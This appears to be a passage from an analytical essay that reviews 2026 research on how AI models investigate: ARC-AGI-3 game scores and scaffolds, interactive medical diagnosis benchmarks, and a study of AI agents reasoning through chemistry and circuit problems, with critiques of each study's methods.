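The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for experience or ability at solving puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without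 penalty. A model that tries everything will use too many actions and lose points even if it wins.

The baseline is more demanding than it may sound. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people completed each game, not that everyone did. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

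When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 games by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked. They also sometimes abandoned a correct hypothesis or stuck with a wrong one. These failures of belief revision look much like those of a player who announces the rule "even numbers going up by two".

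### Forgetting between moves

Some of the failure came from the scaffold. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Under these conditions, a model can't properly carry a belief from one turn to the next.

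Three scaffolds show how much this mattered for the same model on the public games.

| Scaffold used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, which discarded private reasoning and old moves | 13.3% |
| Scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarized old moves | 38.3% |
| Schema, built specifically for finding the rules of such games | 95.35% |

OpenAI's changes gave the model memory but no advice about how to investigate. They tripled its score and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it uses a standard approach without special settings for each company to keep comparisons fair.

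In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a scaffold that makes the model investigate like a physicist. The model decides what the objects in the picture are, writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and checks those predictions against everything that has happened so far. It then uses the program to plan its moves, and revises it when a prediction fails. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98%. The scores are slightly inflated because the system replayed any game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. That rule alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 95%.

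ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two other scaffolds that use the same idea, Retrodict and Tycho. Retrodict requires a proposed rule to explain the recorded history before the model takes any more actions. Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games, can have a second component build and test a program that models the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore write suitable hypotheses and use test results, but it did not organize this work well enough without help. BED-LLM showed something similar for GPT-4o in Twenty Questions. In both cases, software that imposed a careful procedure led to far better results without changing the model.

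### The scores in late 2026

Newer models need much less help. The foundation now reports two kinds of result, described in ARC Prize's testing policy. One comes from the standard scaffold, which lets a model keep notes it chooses to write. The other comes from a provider adapter, which uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations. Neither setup gives the model tools for running code by default. The table combines the foundation's results with figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement.

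| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores come from games that the foundation does not publish. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the same set, which were widely compared in September, were achieved with different scaffolds. With the same scaffold, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

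The adapter preserves information but does not choose experiments, propose rules or check predictions. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking. The higher adapter scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how well these models can investigate when they have a working memory. The standard scores also measure how well the models write notes for themselves. Schema's scores reflect both the model and its scaffold, because the scaffold prescribes the method of inquiry.

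With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Once the strongest models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as people or better. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to win would need more exploration than a person.

In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. Astra thus developed, largely on its own, the procedure that Schema imposes. The human testers had no such tools, so the comparison is not fair.

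Cheaper models still lag behind on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which both supply the examples, but at 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.8% on the same three tests. ARC-AGI-3's games are harder in several ways, including their length, and the scaffold may account for part of the gap. Still, a model can be good at finding a rule in examples someone else chose and very poor when it has to produce the examples itself.

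### What improved the models

*ARC-AGI-3* attributes the earlier progress on ARC-AGI-1 to reasoning. Models with only pretraining did badly on that benchmark regardless of size, and the latest ones still did as of March 2026. Models that reasoned before answering were the first to do well. On this account, next-token prediction alone was not enough, but later training could still add the missing skill.

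It is less certain what models learned from that later training. The foundation believes that developers had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that correctly named the color each number stood for in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned the test or its colors. A model with that much practice would need to discover less to solve a new puzzle.

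The same question arises for interactive games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, the highest verified result at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that reinforcement learning on similar games could have rewarded exploration and rule discovery, although Anthropic has not confirmed this. The article also reports that Opus 5 showed a much smaller gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

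Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on a particular kind of game. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Stating the rules before the first move suggests that the model recognized the game and had little left to find out. The models that now score close to 100% are much stronger than Opus 5, and they played games that the foundation had kept private. But those games all have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a model can learn what such rules tend to look like by practicing on many other games.

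## Diagnosing patients one test at a time

In medicine, a test can cost thousands of dollars or harm the patient, and stopping the tests too early can be fatal. Doctors start with a complaint, draw up a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain it) and order tests to narrow the list. According to the technology news site TechTarget, an April 2026 study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham found that language models with full information gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier step of giving an appropriate differential diagnosis.

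### What the 80% failure rate measures

That study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions in turn about the possible conditions, which tests to order, the diagnosis and the treatment. Most of these questions had several correct options. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched the answers to the manual's options.

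The test presented the case's findings in stages, in a fixed order that did not depend on the model's recommendations, so a model could not miss a fact by failing to ask for it. It therefore measured how well a model interprets incomplete information, but not how well it seeks more.

The 80% also reflects strict scoring, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time and fails the other 80%. With partial credit, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage, about 21 points below final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not design the study to compare models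 with clinicians.

A study in *Science* the same month made that comparison. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues tested a model and attending physicians on 76 emergency department cases. At triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The model's lead was greatest when the least information was available. This counts against the idea that models are especially bad with incomplete information, although here too the model did not have to collect the facts itself.

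### Three rounds of requests

A test of whether models ask for the right facts has to withhold those facts until the model requests them. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models this way on OncoRounds, a set of 20 invented cases of blood cancer and related diseases.

Each case has three rounds: a first visit to a clinic, a hospital stay with scans and biopsies, and a final stage when genetic results are available. On each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or ends the round by giving a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and a treatment plan. Each item earns full credit if correct and half credit if partially correct.

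| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partially correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. Models that obtained more of the available data generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. When a model's first diagnosis was not fully correct, it reached a correct one by the third round only 34.4% of the time.

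Some of the failures are clear cases of premature closure. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, but the patient actually had acute leukemia. In another case, a patient with a lump on his ankle was taking two drugs that doctors often give to people with HIV. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed he had HIV and settled on Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with it. But doctors also prescribe those drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant, and the patient had a relapsed lymphoma.

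Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is that they fail to seek information, not that they lack medical knowledge. They suggest that training mostly on complete cases may contribute to this, which is a medical version of the argument from the data.

### Stricter answers in later rounds

The expected diagnosis became more detailed as the cases went on, so the fall in correct diagnoses does not mean that the models understood the patients less well. In one case, the expected diagnosis in round 1 was "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, and 29 models got it right. By round 3, it was acute myeloid leukemia that had relapsed or resisted treatment, with myelodysplasia-related changes, a complex set of chromosome abnormalities and an adverse risk rating. Only three of the 29 models were still fully correct.

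Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that lost their "correct" rating. Its answer correctly stated that the disease was now acute myeloid leukemia and included both the chromosome abnormalities and the myelodysplasia-related changes. But the answer was only partially correct because it used a different label for the subtype and left out the risk rating.

The recovery rate has the same problem, because it counts partially correct diagnoses as wrong. Of the 323 first diagnoses counted as wrong, 216 were partially correct. In a case where the basic diagnosis stayed the same throughout, all 30 models that were right in round 1 were still right in round 3.

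The models may also have seen grades for their earlier answers, since one model's written reasoning refers to the grades its previous answer had received. If the software marked a broad first diagnosis as correct, some models may have kept it because they saw little need to refine it.

Grading does not explain everything, however. Completely incorrect diagnoses became more common between rounds 2 and 3, and a model that never requests the genetic results cannot reliably name a genetic subtype. Requesting so little information in round 3 probably made the models less accurate, but the study does not show by how much.

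### Whether training on complete cases is to blame

The correlation between obtaining data and scoring well does not prove that asking for more would have helped, because a stronger model might both ask for more and make better use of what it learns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests, 4.3 and 4.1 per round, but scored 64.8% and 40.2%. GLM 4.7 made 5.6 and scored 50.3%. OncoRounds has no condition that gives each model the data it failed to request, which would directly test whether that data improves its diagnosis.

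The models' written reasoning gives only limited support for the claim in the paper's abstract that three biases were the dominant failures: premature closure, anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation). The annotation found reasoning errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning examined, while more than half of all diagnoses were not fully correct. The 8.8% is probably too low, since the annotation left out incomplete workups and missed findings, which the benchmark measured in other ways. Even so, the annotation falls well short of showing that these three biases caused most of the failures.

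The abstract also states that the quality of the reasoning was "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56, so models that reasoned better tended to score better. Even so, highly graded reasoning could lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is possible if the model reasons well from too few facts.

Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' mistakes with those of inexperienced doctors, but no physician took the test. Specialists wrote and reviewed the cases, and one of them checked the automatic grading. The comparison therefore relies on earlier research about doctors, and the study has no human score to set beside the 68.1%.

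The study also did not vary what the models were trained on. All 32 were presumably pretrained on many finished case reports, but they differed greatly in their ability to correct a first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or partially correct first diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of nine. These numbers are small, but the range suggests that pretraining on finished case reports does not by itself determine how a model will behave.

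Newer models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and score. Braitsch and colleagues nevertheless argue that the 68% maximum suggests "a qualitative rather than quantitative barrier". But the best score in this group is weak evidence of a lasting barrier, because the newest models they tested came out in February 2026 and current models are much stronger, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

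### The same cases with and without the search

Other researchers have also given models the complete cases, to measure how much less accurate the models are when they have to ask for the information. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents VivaBench, a benchmark based on the oral examinations that medical students take. A model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, got 35% of final diagnoses exactly right when it had to gather the information itself, and 69% right when it was given the whole case at once.

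*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop in accuracy. Across 15 models and 468 cases, accuracy was 12.75 points lower on average when the models had to request the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.2% to 49.4%, a drop of 16 points compared with 34 in VivaBench, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. Even with all the facts, the model missed about a third of the diagnoses in both tests, which means that having to ask for them was only part of its difficulty.

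Zhan and colleagues' results also bear on the argument from the data. The table compares two of DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which learned by imitating reasoning that a larger model had written, with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

| Model | Accuracy with all the facts | Accuracy when requesting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% |
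| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.4% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.4% | 33.9% |

At both sizes, the distilled model was better at solving a complete case but worse at investigating one. Given the argument from the data, we would expect this if the reasoning the model imitated was mostly about fully stated problems. But the models differ in other ways, and a distilled model might be worse at following the rules of a long exchange. Learning to reason also does not always have this effect. Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can also reason at length, scored 57.7% with all the facts and 45.1% when it had to ask for them.

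Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort VivaBench failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to errors in matching diagnosis codes. A model that leaves the right disease off its list may ask sensible questions about every disease on it and still get the diagnosis wrong.

### Getting lost in a conversation

Models may also do worse in these tests because the facts arrive over many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user reveals how fast he makes snowballs,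 how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

The user would supply the remaining facts without the models having to ask. Even so, average performance fell from about 90% with the full instructions to 65%, and it dropped even in two-turn conversations. Models often guessed the missing details, offered a solution too early and then relied on it too heavily when new facts arrived.

This could explain part of the gap between complete and interactive medical cases. It also fits the argument that a predictor can wrongly treat its own statements as evidence. OncoRounds and VivaBench both require a diagnosis partway through, so the model's early guess becomes part of its later input. In VivaBench, models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not those diagnoses were right. This is only suggestive, because the models had also received new test results.

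Braitsch and colleagues accept that long conversations may have contributed to their results. A case could exceed 10,000 tokens by the last round, when models also requested the least. The length might even help cause the poor requests, if a model that has lost track of the case can no longer identify what is missing.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by listing the facts a model obtained in its interview and asking a fresh copy of the model for a diagnosis based on that list. If the fresh copy did much better, the conversation itself was the problem. If it did no better, the model had probably failed to ask for what it needed. Comparing an interview with a complete case cannot settle this, because the complete case supplies the missing facts and also removes the conversation.

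Neither explanation shows that next-token prediction is the cause. The models Laban and colleagues tested had all gone through post-training, and developers often train models to give a full answer to a single request. That could teach a model to answer before it has all the relevant information.

### Ordering too many tests

OncoRounds suggests that models ask for too little information, but researchers at Microsoft found that a strong model ordered too many tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model with access to the full case answers its requests. If the published case does not mention a test, the second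 model invents a plausible result, so that missing results don't reveal which tests matter.

The researchers charged each visit at $300 and added the price of every test. They compared models working alone with the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a scaffold in which one model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
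- One chooses up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One asks whether a cheaper test or a question would provide the same information.
- One checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The first four roles cover most of the inquiry loop, including weighing a query's value against its cost. The table gives results for physicians, two models working alone, and three versions of the scaffold using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

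| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the scaffold and a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the scaffold and no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For o3, the scaffold's clearest benefit was lower cost. With one panel and no budget, its accuracy gain was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, as they had in Battleship, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

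One patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. With the scaffold, it considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

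Nori and colleagues write that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most for the money. But the basic prompt didn't mention cost and only contained instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The scaffold had a role devoted to saving money. Some of o3's extra spending may therefore be due to its instructions rather than an inability to weigh costs. A version of the basic prompt that included the prices would have been a better comparison.

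The 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years of experience. They would normally refer many such patients to specialists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other outside sources, partly because the original cases are available online. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. The journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the study cannot show how often the models would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

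Memorization is unlikely to explain the models' success. The researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases while developing the scaffold, and most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did about as well on them as on the older cases. A 2025 model could therefore find most of these diagnoses when the right facts were available on request, though it did so wastefully.

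### Choosing each question by its expected information

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the questions directly in *MedClarify*, using a scaffold similar to BED-LLM. On each turn, the model lists possible diseases and writes questions whose answers would support one disease and count against another, plus one question about a disease it has not yet considered. It then simulates a "yes" and a "no" to each question and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities of the diseases. The scaffold selects the question with the highest score. The score combines expected information gain with two measures based on how closely the diseases are related.

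These extra measures address a weakness of counting bits. Suppose four diagnoses are equally likely: three kinds of pneumonia and a heart attack. A question that separates two of the pneumonias from the other two diagnoses yields 1 bit. A question that separates the heart attack from all three pneumonias yields only 0.81 bits, but it may matter far more for the patient. MedClarify uses a standard classification of diseases to favor questions that distinguish between broad groups.

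One test case was a 50-year-old man with severe pain in the lower chest. Without the scaffold's method of choosing questions, the model asked ten questions, mostly about the heart and lungs, and diagnosed a heart problem. With the method, it also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

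Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases after removing symptoms, test results and other clinical details that the model could recover by asking. With Llama 3.3 70B, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering immediately. A simpler version that asked its own questions was only 5.7 points less accurate than MedClarify, so about 21 of the 27 points came from asking ordinary questions.

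Here too, the stronger model benefited less. With GPT-5.1, MedClarify's advantage over the simpler version was only 1.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the set of cases. The 5.7 points may not come entirely from better questions, because MedClarify also updates its probabilities by a form of Bayes' rule. This updating probably helps explain why its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the simpler version.

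*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) applies the same idea to medical tests instead of questions, using a Bayesian method called ACTMED to choose which test to order next. ACTMED gave more accurate diagnoses and better-calibrated probabilities than the methods it was compared with, including on a varied set of 114 cases. By contrast, Hartmann and colleagues' training on Twenty Questions barely changed accuracy on medical cases.

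In MedClarify's tests, a language model plays the patient and gives clear answers. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and hold back what embarrasses them. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which psychiatrists play the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario has a role sheet with the patient's history, psychological defenses and conditions for revealing guarded facts. The psychiatrist decides during the conversation whether the model's questions warrant an answer, so the model has to work out what to ask and how to ask it.

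## Chemistry and circuit experiments run by AI agents

In most of the medical tests, researchers scored the information a model requested and the diagnosis it reached. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also covers the steps in between. The researchers ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on laboratory problems and labeled each step in a sample of the runs. They concluded that the agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically, and that the cause is the model rather than the scaffold. The labeled runs contain clear lapses of reasoning, but the evidence about their cause is much weaker.

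### From set procedures to open questions

The researchers built a testing framework called Corral, with problems from eight domains. In four of them, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure correctly:

- operating a real atomic force microscope, which measures a surface by moving a fine tip across it
- simulating how the atoms in a material move
- building a model of a molecule attached to a catalyst's surface
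- training a program to predict the formation energies of materials

In the fifth domain, the agent works backward from a target molecule to ingredients it can buy within a budget. The other three are open inquiries, in which the agent has to discover the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

In the ion problems, the agent receives a simulated sample and has to name the metal ions dissolved in it. It can add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity, hold a drop in a flame and look up the colors that different ions produce. Software calculates each result from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited and every flame test uses a milliliter, so the agent can't try everything. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions that behave very differently. The hardest has at least 15, some of which react alike.

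Suppose the sample contains either silver or lead. Adding chloride produces a white solid in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about which metal is present. But it needs that solid for the next test. Ammonia dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride, so adding it gives the agent a full bit of information. As with the key to the lodge in the stolen-painting case, a good plan may include a step that reveals nothing by itself.

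In the circuit problems, the agent measures the resistance between pairs of points and has to work out how 6 to 13 or more resistors connect them. A reading of 5 ohms could come from one 5-ohm resistor or from two 10-ohm resistors in parallel, so the agent needs more measurements to decide between the possible layouts.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and next action in a single text. In structured tool calling, it sends the action in a separate, fixed format. Otherwise the scaffolds work the same way, adding each result to the conversation and calling the model again. Each cell below gives the average score with ReAct, then with tool calling.

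| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a catalyst surface | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Train a predictor | 73% / 100% | 73% / 53% | 0% / 80% |
| Plan a synthesis (easiest version) | 85% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 5% / 78% |
| Recover a circuit | 73% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 47% |
| Identify a molecule (easier version) | 42% / 25% | 2% / 6% | 4% / 6% |
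| Identify ions (easiest version) | 60% / 56% | 6% / 6% | 16% / 16% |
| Identify ions (hardest version) | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |

Agents generally scored lower on the open inquiries, but some set procedures were also hard. On the two microscope problems with the least guidance, every agent scored zero except GPT-OSS-120B with tool calling, which scored 40% on one.

### Labeling the steps

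A trace is the full record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the traces in two stages. It first identified what each step did, using categories like these from an imaginary ion problem:

- **Hypothesis:** the agent suggests that the sample contains silver.
- **Test:** it adds chloride.
- **Evidence:** a white solid forms.
- **Judgment:** the agent reasons that lead would also produce a white solid.
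- **Update:** it changes its hypothesis to "silver or lead".
- **Commitment:** it settles on an answer.

In the second stage, Claude linked related steps, for example a test to its result and the result to a judgment based on it. Software then searched these networks of linked steps for good and bad patterns of reasoning. It counted a result as unused if the result had no link to any later step.

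| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Evidence against a hypothesis led to a revised one | 26% |
| Several independent tests addressed one hypothesis | 7% |
| Evidence led to a new hypothesis | 65% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out a molecule's formula and obtained a list of 20 possible structures, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. In another, it compared a simulated spectrum of its proposed molecule with the measured spectrum and found that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but only three in the experiment. It concluded that the proposal was wrong, but later attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the same molecule.

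Scoring only the final answer can hide such problems. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines 28 runs in which coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight runs, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and that reasoning failed when conditions changed. But when the researchers gave five agents partly false background information, all five rejected the false part because of what they observed.

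### What the 68% includes

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent left evidence unused at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. It is not the share of evidence ignored. If an agent uses 95% of its results, each run produces 20, and lapses are independent, about 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) will contain at least one lapse, so a long run by a careful agent can easily count as a failure.

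The labeling rules also required Claude to count every tool result as evidence, including file lists and error messages, some of which an agent may have no reason to mention again. This may help explain why evidence went unused in 82% of traces from set procedures but only 60% of those from open inquiries, where using it matters most. Although agents left hypotheses untested more often in open inquiries (63%) than overall, the lower rate of unused evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that their reasoning did not adapt to the problem.

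The measure also doesn't track ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude made more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. A comparison of successful and failed runs of similar length would show whether unused evidence leads to wrong answers.

The labeling instructions may also have inflated the rate, because Claude had to omit any link it was unsure about, and each omitted link could make a result look unused. Claude also read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss that an agent had used a result much later. Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time. However, that figure appears to cover only the labels and links Claude produced, so it provides little information about the links Claude missed.

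The overall 26% for belief revision covers all traces, including those in which the agent was right from the start or met no contrary evidence, so it is not the rate at which agents changed their minds when they should have. A better comparison is between how often agents revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence and how often they left a contradiction unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, while the figures for GPT-4o were 21% and 24%. Some traces may contain both, but Claude does not seem to refuse to change its mind. The revision figures are somewhat uncertain. They come from a table in an appendix whose text gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, though the table's figures fit better with the overall 26%.

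The researchers write that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they scored no human traces and had no chemists or engineers solve the same problems. A chemist's notebook would probably also contain unused readings and untested ideas. Without a human baseline, the study can't show how far the agents fall short of human scientists, who also tend to look for confirming evidence.

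### Giving agents part of a successful run

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier run. They had agents attempt each problem 15 times and chose the problems solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. They then took a successful run and copied either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two into a new agent's history. The software repeated the copied actions so that the samples and files were in the right state when the new agent took over. The agent didn't know that the steps were copied. The researchers did the same with failed runs.

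When the agents had to train a predictor of material properties, receiving just the first one or two successful steps of a run raised their success rate. But when they had to identify ions or molecules, or plan a synthesis, their success rate rose only if they received nearly the whole run.

The researchers take this as evidence that better scaffolding can't fix the agents' reasoning in open inquiries. But the early steps of an inquiry may be the ones any agent would take. An agent identifying ions might begin by listing the possible ions and checking its reagents, so being given those steps would help it very little. In a set procedure, the first steps might already settle which data to use and how to prepare them.

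The result near the end is also hard to interpret, because a nearly complete run contains the earlier agent's tests, results and reasoning, and may come close to stating the answer. The new agent might succeed because it received good evidence or because the earlier agent had already interpreted that evidence. Giving the new agent only the actions and results, without the reasoning, would separate these explanations. Similarly, giving a model a record of well-chosen guesses shows whether it can use the feedback.

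According to the abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persist even when the agents are given nearly complete successful runs. But this experiment measured only success, which rose sharply in that condition. It did not measure how often the agents ignored evidence or revised their beliefs.

Failed runs had the opposite effect. When agents identifying ions or molecules inherited the later steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. This is consistent with a model trusting its own earlier statements too much, because the inherited reasoning looked like its own. But a failed run may also have used up much of the sample on uninformative tests. In the predictor problems, agents still succeeded at least 40% of the time after inheriting steps from a failed run.

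The researchers also calculated the chance that several attempts at the same problem would all succeed. For ions and molecules, this chance fell below 5% after four to six attempts. Even an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% chance of five successes in a row, so the calculation adds little to the ordinary success rates.

### Whether the underlying model is at fault

The claim about the underlying model rests mainly on a statistical analysis with two stages. In the first, the researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions about every domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated each model's ability from a standard formula used in educational testing:

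p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1 and the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

The second stage of the analysis used these ability estimates, along with the domain, difficulty level, scaffold and length of the tool descriptions, to predict success on the laboratory problems. Of the variance in success that the analysis could explain, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

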